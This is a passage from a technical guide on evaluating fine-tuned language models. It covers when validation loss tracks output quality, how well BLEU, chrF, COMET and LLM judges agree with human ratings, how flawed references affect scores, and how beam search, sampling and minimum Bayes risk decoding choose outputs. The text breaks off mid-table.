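| flat | flat | flat | differences too small to detect | the last |

*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model whose overlap with the references rose while its usefulness fell. The model shortens what a coding agent has to read by dropping the parts the agent won't need. A teacher model supplied the references, and the last checkpoint's outputs overlapped with them the most. But that checkpoint dropped only about 20% of the segments it should have, compared with 32% for a checkpoint a few hundred steps earlier. Three earlier checkpoints were nearly equal on the metrics, so the developers chose among them by how they behaved on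 live traffic.

The second group of held-out examples matters because the best of many checkpoints owes part of its score to luck. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this effect in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using 75 runs, most of them on mathematics. They picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half of the test questions. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

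### Likelihood and BLEU in translation

Lee, Tran and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for translation in *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation*, across different models as well as checkpoints. They used five tasks: English to German, German to English, English to Romanian, Romanian to English, and German to English for TED talks.

The models came from three families. The first was autoregressive Transformers, which write one token at a time, like the models discussed so far. The other two predict all the tokens at once, which is much faster, and rely on hidden variables to coordinate the words. One draws those variables from a simple Gaussian distribution and the other from a more flexible one called a normalising flow. These are the results for English to German:

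| Model | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | Rank | BLEU | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, base | −1.23 | 1 | 18.57 | 4 |
| Transformer, big | −1.35 | 2 | 29.39 | 1 |
| Flow, small | −1.41 | 3 | 18.17 | 5 |
| Transformer, base | −1.44 | 4 | 28.18 | 2 |
| Gaussian, large | −1.47 | 5 | 17.33 | 6 |
| Gaussian, base | −1.51 | 6 | 15.74 | 7 |
| Transformer, small | −1.77 | 7 | 24.54 | 3 |

Within each family, the two rankings agree perfectly. Across all seven models, the formula above gives a correlation of only 0.36. The small Transformer has the worst likelihood in the table but beats every flow and Gaussian model by at least about 6 BLEU.

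A flow model had the best likelihood on all five tasks but trailed the best Transformer by 5 to 11 BLEU. Lee and colleagues conclude that the flow models translated worst of all, but their results support this mainly for models trained on another model's translations. When both were trained on human translations, the base flow model beat the base Gaussian model on four of the five tasks. The likelihoods are also not perfectly comparable, because the flow and Gaussian models were given the correct output length.

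The perfect agreement among Transformers is based on few models: three sizes for each German task, two for each Romanian task and one for the TED talks. Larger models would probably do better on both likelihood and BLEU anyway. The results across training checkpoints are stronger evidence. On English to German, the Pearson correlation between likelihood and BLEU (calculated from the values, not their ranks) was 0.93 for the base Transformer, 0.83 for the Gaussian model and 0.68 for the flow model. Some of that agreement may come from early checkpoints that did badly on both.

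The correlation reversed when the training data changed. Lee and colleagues also trained the models on translations written by a Transformer (distillation), but still measured likelihood on human translations. The correlation across checkpoints fell to −0.76 for the base Transformer and about −0.9 for the other two, so checkpoints that assigned lower probability to human translations tended to score higher on BLEU. A developer who fine-tunes on a stronger model's text but measures loss on human references could see the same reversal. Using held-out references from the same source as the training references would avoid this mismatch.

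### How long to fine-tune a language model

Loss was not always a good guide in early work on instruction following, although the translation results suggest it should be for autoregressive models, which include nearly all of today's language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. Validation loss was lowest after one epoch, but they trained for 16 because human ratings and reward model scores kept improving. They used the reward model to choose the final checkpoint.

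Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw the same thing in *LIMA*, with a 65-billion-parameter model and only 1,000 training examples. Perplexity on held-out text rose as the model's answers got better. They used 50 held-out prompts to choose a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

In *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 4,000 examples had its lowest loss at epoch 2, when its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 16.5%. Choosing the checkpoint by win rate on held-out prompts instead led to epoch 11, which had an AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 29.8%.

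O'Neill and colleagues, who work at the company Baseten, provide the best evidence on where the limits are. They fine-tuned models on four customer tasks and had a language model judge the outputs. In 224 runs with different learning rates and batch sizes, loss was a fair to good guide. For a given base model and tuning method, the rank correlation between loss and judged quality was between 0.38 and 0.88 in the expected direction. (The 0.38 comes from a group of only 32 runs, in which two of the four tasks showed almost no relation.)

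When Baseten varied the number of epochs, loss no longer predicted the score. In every case, loss reached its minimum by about the second epoch and then rose, by 40–120% on the harder tasks by the eighth, while the judged quality held steady or improved. Growing overconfidence, as in the two-token example earlier, could explain why loss rose without quality falling. However, the judge wasn't independent, because Baseten had refined every training example until it passed the same evaluation. A high score therefore partly means that the model imitates its training data well.

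Comparing loss between model families failed here too. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen3 models of similar size on the agent tasks, but the judge gave them lower scores. Such comparisons are unreliable partly because each family splits text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters corrects only for this difference.

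Chang and colleagues report less dramatic results. Within a run, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points of accuracy. On average, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was 0.76 points less accurate than the last one (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32). In the 60 mathematics runs with complete records, choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on about 300 held-out problems beat choosing by loss by 0.71 points, but only matched keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no validation. Twelve new runs on commonsense questions showed the same pattern.

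They also tried a method that needs no reference answers. It takes the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, and keeps the checkpoint that agrees with those answers most often. This beat choosing by loss by 0.85 points but, again, had no clear advantage over using the last checkpoint. The tasks all have short, checkable answers, and the gap may be larger for open-ended writing, as the AlpacaEval result suggests. Chang and colleagues also point out that *Don't stop me now* found evidence for choosing by loss with small classifiers.

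### What the task score leaves out

A rising score on one task can hide worse performance on others. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *TMS*, named for trajectory-mixed supervision, their method of training a model on outputs from its own earlier checkpoints. In the example, they instead used ordinary SFT to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems, with solutions written by a larger model. They also tested it on ARC-C, a set of multiple-choice science questions that were not in the training data.

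| Step | MATH accuracy | ARC-C accuracy | Validation loss | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.1% | 66.9% | 1.88 | 1.85 |
| 500 | 52.5% | 59.1% | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 56.5% | 52.3% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 2,000 | 61.2% | 49.5% | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 45.2% | 0.98 | 0.04 |

After step 1,000, validation loss more than doubles while MATH accuracy rises by another 6 points. Two-thirds of the drop on ARC-C came in the first 1,000 steps, when validation loss was still improving, although Khan and colleagues connect the drop with the rising loss. If a developer had stopped training at the lowest loss, the model would already have lost 14.6 points on ARC-C.

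The table describes one run without error bars, and its number of steps seems inconsistent with the stated training set-up of two epochs and 256 examples per step. At that batch size, 5,000 steps would use 1.28 million examples, but MATH has only 7,500 training problems. The paper's main results also give 42.3% on ARC-C for ordinary SFT of this model, at the same MATH accuracy. The exact numbers are therefore doubtful, though the direction is plausible.

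O'Neill and colleagues found similar damage with other models and tasks. They used IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions that a program can check. When they fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on one customer-support task, its IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of their comparisons, most steeply on instruction-heavy tasks. If users will ask the model for anything beyond the training task, this damage may be a better reason than the loss to stop training early.

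### When reinforcement learning comes next

SFT is often only the first stage, and reinforcement learning (RL) then trains the model on its own answers, rewarding the correct ones. In that case the developer needs the checkpoint that will be best *after* RL, and the usual advice partly reverses. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models on mathematics, using more than a million GPU hours, to see which measurements after SFT predict the final accuracy. These are the rank correlations for models that differed in the number of SFT examples and epochs:

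| Prediction based on | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy with 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Here RL followed SFT, and held-out loss predicted performance after RL better than accuracy after SFT did. Training for more epochs on the same data kept raising accuracy after SFT, but the overtrained models gained less from RL. When SFT is the last stage, held-out loss is a poor guide to how long to train.

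The measure in the last row, pass@64, is the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. To estimate pass@*k*, a developer samples *n* answers, counts the *c* correct ones and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

on average over the problems. With one correct answer out of four, for instance, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5. The measure suits this purpose because RL of this kind can learn from a problem only if the model sometimes solves it. SFT can raise single-attempt accuracy without doing much for pass@*k*. In Khan and colleagues' MATH experiment, SFT raised accuracy with one attempt from 48.1% to 62.4%, but accuracy with 100 attempts only from 62.0% to 66.0%.

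When the SFT datasets differed, single-attempt accuracy predicted the ranking after RL with a correlation of about 0.7, while pass@64 had a correlation of 0.94 or more. For instance, training on the shortest examples raised accuracy quickly but led to worse results after RL. Kang and colleagues didn't use loss for this comparison because each dataset had its own held-out examples, so the losses weren't comparable. They left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of the correlations because its accuracy after RL hardly depended on its SFT. The work covers only mathematics, so these predictors may not do as well in other domains.

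A small experiment shows that models with equal scores can have very different prospects. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles in an invented notation. Some puzzles asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version learned only to reason forwards, one learned only to reason backwards, and one was trained on a random mix of both.

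The forward, backward and mixed models all scored about 80% after SFT. After RL on longer puzzles, the forward model reached about 60% and the backward model about 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95%. The mixed model had been picking its method at random, and RL taught it which one suited each kind of puzzle. The other two had only one method each. Repeated sampling should reveal the difference before RL starts, because a model that picks the right method half the time will pick it at least once in eight attempts on more than 99% of puzzles.

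### When to rely on the loss

A developer can reasonably use loss to choose a learning rate or batch size if the base model, the data and the number of epochs stay the same and the held-out references come from the same source as the training data. The developer can then compare many runs with little compute and generate outputs only for the best few. A difference in loss too small to distinguish from noise is still no reason to prefer one run.

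Loss alone is not a safe basis for deciding how many epochs to train for, or for choosing between model families or datasets. Those decisions require generating outputs on held-out inputs, scoring them, and having people read some of them. If that is too expensive, the evidence better supports keeping the last checkpoint of a run of modest, planned length than keeping the one with the lowest loss. However, if the model will go on to RL, a clear rise in held-out loss is a reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint, and pass@*k* is worth measuring despite the extra samples it needs.

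## Choosing a measure of quality: BLEU, ROUGE, learned metrics and human judgement

Human ratings are usually the better guide to quality, but they cost money and raters disagree, so researchers use a metric for most day-to-day decisions. They test a metric by collecting human ratings of many systems' outputs, scoring the same outputs with the metric, and measuring how well the two agree. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) does this every year, so the evidence on metrics is much better for translation than for summarisation.

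### How people rate outputs

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes the two rating protocols in the 2025 test. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater marks each faulty stretch of text, labels the error minor or major, and then sets a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect"). In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater also gives each error a category, but there is no slider. The score is the sum of the error penalties, generally −1 for a minor error and −5 for a major one, so a translation with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. For 2026, WMT moved to a contrastive form of ESA, in which raters see three outputs at once (WMT, 2026).

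Absolute scores vary a lot from one rater to the next. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Some of that spread comes from some raters being stricter than others, which matters little if the same person rates both outputs in a comparison. But the annotators also agreed with an expert panel on which of two translations was better only 54.7% of the time on average. Tencent's LLM judge agreed with the panel 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators. Its scores varied by only 3.3 points over ten runs, but it could still make the same mistake each time.

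Raters do better when they compare two outputs on a stated criterion. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare pairs of Chinese translations, allowing ties. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement on overall quality was 0.66 for translations from English and 0.75 for those from Russian. Agreement on consistency of style was lower, at 0.57 and 0.62. One of the six translation systems was clearly weaker than the rest, which made some of the comparisons easy.

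Agreement among raters also helps us interpret a metric's agreement with them. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.78–0.83 for metrics and 0.96 for human annotators on chemistry texts, a domain the metrics hadn't seen. If the annotators had agreed with each other at only 0.8, the same metrics would have looked about as good as another rater.

### How to test a metric

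System-level agreement means that a metric's average scores over a test set rank systems in the same order as people do. A developer needs this when choosing between checkpoints. Segment-level agreement is about individual outputs, and matters more for filtering training data or picking the best of several candidates.

WMT measures the first with soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For every pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a value $p^H$ between 0 and 1 for how confidently they put one system above the other. The same test on the metric's scores gives $p^m$. Then

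$$\text{SPA} = 1 - \text{average over pairs of } |p^H - p^m|$$

If the human ratings give 0.02 for a pair and the metric gives 0.30, the metric's penalty for that pair is 0.28. A metric with no information about the systems scores around 0.5.

For segments, the 2025 test took pairs of translations of the same source and counted how often the metric and the rater agreed on which was better, or that the two were tied. The 2026 test used Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) proposed. PDP takes the difference in score between two translations of the same source and correlates the metric's differences with the raters'.

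The outcome also depends on which systems are in the test. A translation can fail in adequacy, by changing the meaning, or in fluency, by reading badly. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, describe the balance between the two as

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. When every system is fluent and they differ only in accuracy, β is near 1, and a metric that ignores fluency can come out on top. Recent WMT data with MQM ratings lean towards adequacy. A developer whose checkpoints differ mainly in style therefore can't assume that the best metric at WMT is the best one for them.

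### Translation metrics in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 figures below are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The 2026 figures cover eight translation directions, and *Hy-MT3* reproduces them from that year's official findings. chrF is similar to BLEU, but it compares runs of characters instead of words and also measures recall. spBLEU is BLEU computed on pieces of words. CometKiwi is a version of COMET that needs no reference.

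| Metric | Uses a reference | 2025 system level | 2025 segment level | 2026 system level | 2026 segment level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | yes | 0.769 | 0.543 | – | – |
| spBLEU | yes | 0.789 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF | yes | 0.786 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.770 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| MetricX-25, reference version | yes | 0.749 | 0.539 | – | – |
| CometKiwi-22 | no | 0.551 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
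| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.840 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Claude 4 as judge | no | 0.834 | 0.352 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | no | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | no | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| Control that sees only the source | no | 0.495 | 0.193 | – | – |

The 2025 system-level column leaves out translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them on metrics, a problem that a later section covers. The segment-level column includes these systems, which may lower the figures for COMET and MetricX. The methods changed between the two years, so metrics can be compared only within the same year.

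LLM judges were best at ranking systems in both years, without seeing a reference. chrF and BLEU did surprisingly well. Word overlap can badly misjudge single sentences, as the cat sentences in the first section showed, but many of those errors even out over a test set. In 2025 chrF, which dates from 2015, did slightly better than COMET-22, although trained metrics had led in the years before. Lavie and colleagues don't have a firm explanation, but they had deliberately picked difficult source texts, with longer segments and a wider range of languages than before, and trained metrics tend to be weaker on material unlike their training data.

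The segment-level results seem to contradict each other, since general-purpose LLMs were well behind chrF in 2025 and well ahead of it in 2026. The newer models are stronger, but part of the change may come from how each test treats ties. The control gives every translation of a source the same score, so it is right only when the rater also has a tie, which apparently happened in about 19% of pairs. If so, guessing an order at random would score about 0.40, and Claude 4 scored lower than that. A judge that gives round-number scores will produce many ties where the raters had none, and the 2025 measure counts each of these as an error, while PDP does not.

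A metric can rank varied systems well and still be of little use for comparing two similar checkpoints. Lavie and colleagues estimated the score difference needed for an 80% chance that human ratings would also differ significantly. The threshold was 3.0 points for BLEU, 2.8 for chrF, 0.017 for COMET-22 (on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1) and 6.1 out of 100 for GPT-4.1. By that standard, the gain of 1.74 BLEU from beam search in the first section is too small to count on. A difference of 0.87 BLEU was usually enough for statistical significance on BLEU itself, so a significant gain can easily be too small for readers to notice. Averages over several languages need extra care because *XQ-MEval* (2026) found that metrics score translations of the same quality differently in different languages.

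Good outputs are also harder to tell apart than bad ones. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) examines the translations that raters scored highest for 1,409 paragraphs from the 2025 test. Within this group, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX-24, 0.17 for xCOMET (a larger relative of COMET) and 0.07 for CometKiwi, all without a reference. The ratings averaged 94 out of 100, which leaves little variation for any metric to detect, but the MetricX result shows that there was some. Outputs from a model that has already had a good deal of fine-tuning may be just as hard to tell apart.

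Metrics can also miss complete failures. Some systems in the 2025 test wrote Serbian in the Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric identified translations with a human score below 10, using F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure. On Serbian, a second human rater had an F1 of 86%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1, 42% for COMET-22 and 17% for chrF.

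### ROUGE and summaries

ROUGE is less well supported than BLEU as a measure of quality. A translation has to convey everything in the source, but two good summaries of an article may include different facts, so low overlap with the reference is weaker evidence of a bad summary than of a bad translation. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) compared metrics with human ratings of news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Averaged over the four, the rank correlation with the ratings was about 0.2 for ROUGE and 0.51 for GPT-4 as a judge.

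A well-known failure of ROUGE occurred in a comparison of fine-tuned and prompted models. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) asked people to choose between news summaries from models fine-tuned on reference summaries and from GPT-3, which was given only a short instruction. People clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but ROUGE scored them well below the fine-tuned models'. The fine-tuned models had learned the references' wording and length, which raises ROUGE scores. Comparing the models by the likelihood they assigned to the references would probably have led to the same mistake. The other automatic metrics in the study, including some that used no reference, couldn't reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries either.

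Prompted general-purpose models have since become the usual way to summarise text, and they now do much of the evaluation too. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) cites several studies in which ChatGPT and similar models agreed with human ratings of text better than the older metrics did. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of work on describing program code in plain language, finds that BLEU and ROUGE often correlate weakly with human preference there as well. But in one study it covers, higher BLEU scores went with higher human ratings, and BLEU did better than ROUGE-L. In another, an LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.25–0.45 with BLEU and ROUGE and at 0.70–0.85 with metrics that compare meaning. These correlations are between automatic scores, and experts were used only to check the judge.

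### When the reference isn't the best answer

BLEU, ROUGE and SFT all treat the reference as the right answer, which is a mistake whenever a model's own output is better.

In November 2026, Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, checked how often this happens in translation. WMT's raters score the human reference alongside the systems, without special treatment, so it has a rank like any other entrant:

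| Year | Languages | Rank of the reference | Reference segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two references) | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 | 86.7% |
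| 2024 | English–German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two references) | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 31.8% |

The ranks are better evidence than the share of segments with errors, because raters and guidelines changed between years and the competing systems make errors too. A reference with errors in 86% of its segments came first in 2022, and one with errors in 19% came eighth in 2024. The ranks are especially useful for English–German, the only language pair in all three years, where the human translations fell from the top to the middle of the field.

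The 2025 results are more mixed. Lavie and colleagues report that the reference was alone in the top group for five language pairs, including English to Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. It ranked near the middle for English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. Whether references are still the best text available seems to depend on the languages and on who wrote the references.

Poor references hurt overlap metrics most. System-level agreement with people was lower on the three language pairs with mediocre references than on the five with excellent ones, by about 0.15 for BLEU and chrF but only 0.04 for COMET-22. Several judges that use no reference agreed with people better on those three pairs, so the pairs weren't simply harder to score.

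COMET depends on the reference more than that suggests. It also reads the source, and Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, tested which of the two affects the score more. They kept a good translation fixed and swapped in either an unrelated source or an unrelated reference. On German to English, the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.85 with the wrong source and to 0.43 with the wrong reference. Across all languages, the wrong reference lowered the score more than ten times as much as the wrong source. Real references are rarely unrelated to the source, so this is an extreme test, but it shows that COMET mostly measures closeness to the reference. Gain and colleagues argue that accuracy should be judged against the source. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", the proposal could be either man's. If the reference specifies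 one of them, a metric may penalise a translation that correctly keeps the ambiguity.

Kim and colleagues damaged the references more subtly, with changes such as typing errors, added sentences and reversed negations. Most metrics gave lower scores with the damaged reference, as they should, except when the damage was a changed name. With wrong names in the reference, chrF rated the same translation higher than with the correct ones in 98% of cases, and MetricX-24 did so in 23%. chrF's average rise was 43 points, far more than a few changed names should produce, and something in how they built that part of the test may explain it. Wrong names also affected comparisons between systems, reversing the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine systems.

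There are good arguments for using references. The most direct evidence comes from metrics that took part in the 2025 test both with and without one. With a reference, TASER, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 model, improved from 0.833 to 0.846 at the system level and from 0.499 to 0.549 at the segment level. MetricX-25 also improved at both levels. For writing tasks, *RAVEL* (2026) removed parts of an LLM judge's instructions one at a time and found that a high-quality reference improved its agreement with people the most. In *LocQE* (2026), which concerns translation for companies' local markets, people preferred a professional's corrected version 61% of the time and the original machine translation 14% of the time. However, *PEAR* (2026) describes a metric that compares two translations without a reference and did better than metrics that had one.

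These findings are compatible because a capable judge can use the helpful parts of a flawed reference and disregard the rest, while BLEU and the SFT loss cannot. So a reference may be worth showing to a judge even long after it is no longer worth imitating. Machine-made replacements are also risky. Ten language pairs in WMT's 2026 translation task had no human reference, and Kanojia and colleagues built substitutes by choosing among the outputs of seven models. When they chose a leading model's translation, the substitute was level with the strongest systems in the competition, but otherwise it was up to 17 points worse out of 100.

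A developer can test their own references the way WMT does, by mixing them with the model's outputs and having raters compare them blind. If raters prefer the model's outputs at least half the time, matching those references more closely is no longer a sensible goal.

### With no budget, a small one or a large one

If there is no money for human ratings, the best measure for translation is a strong LLM judge given the source, and also the reference if it is good. For summaries, the evidence also supports using an LLM judge over ROUGE. Such judges can be biased towards whichever output comes first, or towards text from their own model, so it is worth running each comparison in both orders and using a judge from a different developer. For translation, chrF takes little compute and can serve as a second check. If it disagrees with the judge, it is worth reading some outputs. Checking separately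 that the output is in the right language also takes little compute. Kanojia and colleagues needed this check because their reference-free metrics had picked about 145 documents in the wrong language out of 3,277, most often Russian or Ukrainian in place of Kazakh or Belarusian. Developers can use published ratings, such as WMT's, to test a metric on similar material for free.

A small budget goes further in combination with a metric. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to this purpose. People rate two systems' outputs for a random sample of inputs, and the metric scores those and many more. The estimated difference in quality is

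$$\hat\delta = \lambda\,\bar m_U + \left(\bar h_L - \lambda\,\bar m_L\right)$$

Here $\bar h_L$ is the average human difference on the rated inputs, $\bar m_L$ and $\bar m_U$ are the metric's average differences on the rated and unrated inputs, and λ is the weight on the metric. Suppose the new model is 4 points ahead by the metric on 2,000 unrated inputs. On 200 rated inputs, it is 3.5 points ahead by the metric but only 1 point ahead by human ratings. With λ at 1, the estimate is 4 + (1 − 3.5), or 1.5 points. The rated inputs correct for the metric's bias, so for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, however large that bias is.

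The saving depends on how strongly the metric's differences correlate with the human ones across inputs. With many unrated inputs and the best λ, the share of ratings saved is about the square of that correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them and one of 0.3 saves 9%. The best judges of 2026, with a PDP of about 0.74, might save half, but PDP pools many systems, and the saving would probably be smaller for two similar checkpoints.

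Another way to get more from a rating budget is to skip inputs on which the systems say nearly the same thing. In 2025, WMT's raters saw only the half of the inputs with the most varied translations. Because the results then describe only those inputs, they are more useful for deciding which model is better than for measuring how much better it is.

A developer with a large budget can pay for ESA or MQM ratings of every system on the same inputs, with at least two raters for each output and some items shared across raters to identify unreliable ones. MQM is worth the extra work if the developer needs to know what kinds of errors to fix. With this many ratings, the developer can also test several metrics on the actual task and use the best one between rounds of human rating, or train a reward model, which a later section covers. Because how well a metric compares with others depends on the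 systems tested, the developer should repeat the comparison when the models change substantially.

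## Choosing better outputs without retraining

A developer with a good measure of quality can use it to choose the model's outputs as well as to evaluate them. The model generates several candidates for each input, and a metric or judge picks one. This is the easiest remedy to set up because it doesn't change the weights after SFT, but each output takes more computation. It works because an SFT model often assigns a reasonable probability to a good answer without ranking it first.

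### When the most probable output is a bad one

Greedy decoding and beam search look for a probable output, but they often miss the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, managed to find it. Every added token lowers a text's probability, so their search could drop a partial translation once it became less probable than the best complete translation found so far. They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German Transformer:

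| Search | BLEU | Most probable output missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation contained no text. Beam search did well partly because it failed to find these empty translations. This helps explain an earlier finding in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) that quality falls when the beam is too wide. The best beam size ranged from 4 to about 30, depending on the language pair.

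An empty translation can be the most probable output because it has no variants, while the many good translations of a long sentence split the probability between them. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* that this can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a share ε of the training examples contain one of ten equally common bad texts instead. Each bad text then has probability ε/10, and each good one has (1−ε)/2¹⁰⁰. A bad text is the most probable output as soon as ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model gives a bad text the highest probability, but sampling from the model produces one only once in a trillion samples.

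Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence from real translation models. On German and English news, the distinct translations among those samples together covered only 7–9% of the probability on average. When the samples for a sentence included an empty translation, it usually appeared only once. The samples also matched the lengths and word choices of human translations better than beam search did. Eikema and Aziz therefore blame the search for the most probable output more than likelihood training. But a single random sample is a poor replacement for beam search. On the same news text, samples averaged 23.6 on METEOR, a word-matching metric, compared with 37.1 for beam search.

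Repetition is the usual failure in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens. 74% of the continuations ended in a loop with greedy decoding, and 29% did with 16-beam search. Top-p sampling at 0.95 reduced this to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% for human text. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, so the model had trouble escaping a loop. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, which would mean that good writing is never the most probable text.

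### How far this holds for current models

Fine-tuning on instructions reduces the problem of empty outputs. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable outputs of three 7-billion-parameter models on 1,000 prompts. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the original LLaMA, but for only 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two fine-tuned versions. The remaining empty outputs were mostly for open-ended questions, which have many good answers.

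Looping has come back in models that reason at length before answering. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models rarely looped.

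Imperfect learning seems to cause much of the looping. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, while the teacher whose reasoning it had learned from looped in 4%. Pipis and colleagues offer an explanation based on the likelihood objective. Suppose the teacher takes a useful next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, likelihood training leads it to give each of them a probability of 14%. Restating the fact, at 30%, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding always picks it. A higher temperature breaks the loops, but the students still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

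In translation, the source text limits what the model can sensibly write, and small beams remain common. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives 4 to 10 as the typical size in production systems, and *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) cites evidence that beam search also works well with large language models. But widening the beam may not help much. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), larger beams increased the overlap between a fine-tuned language model's output and the references but barely changed its COMET score. Other ways of choosing a translation are therefore best compared with a small beam.

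### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding picks the output that agrees best with everything else the model might have written.

1. Sample *N* outputs from the model for the same input.
2. Take one of them as a candidate and treat all the samples as if they were references.
3. Score the candidate against each of these stand-in references with a metric, and average the scores.
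4. Repeat for every candidate, and return the one with the highest average.

With *H* for the set of samples and *u* for the metric,

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{r \in H} u(h, r)$$

Suppose a model can write only three outputs, A with probability 0.4, and B and C with probability 0.3 each. B and C are two wordings of the same translation and have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. A has a similarity of 0.1 to both, and every output has a similarity of 1 to itself.

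| Candidate | Against A (0.4) | Against B (0.3) | Against C (0.3) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.58 |

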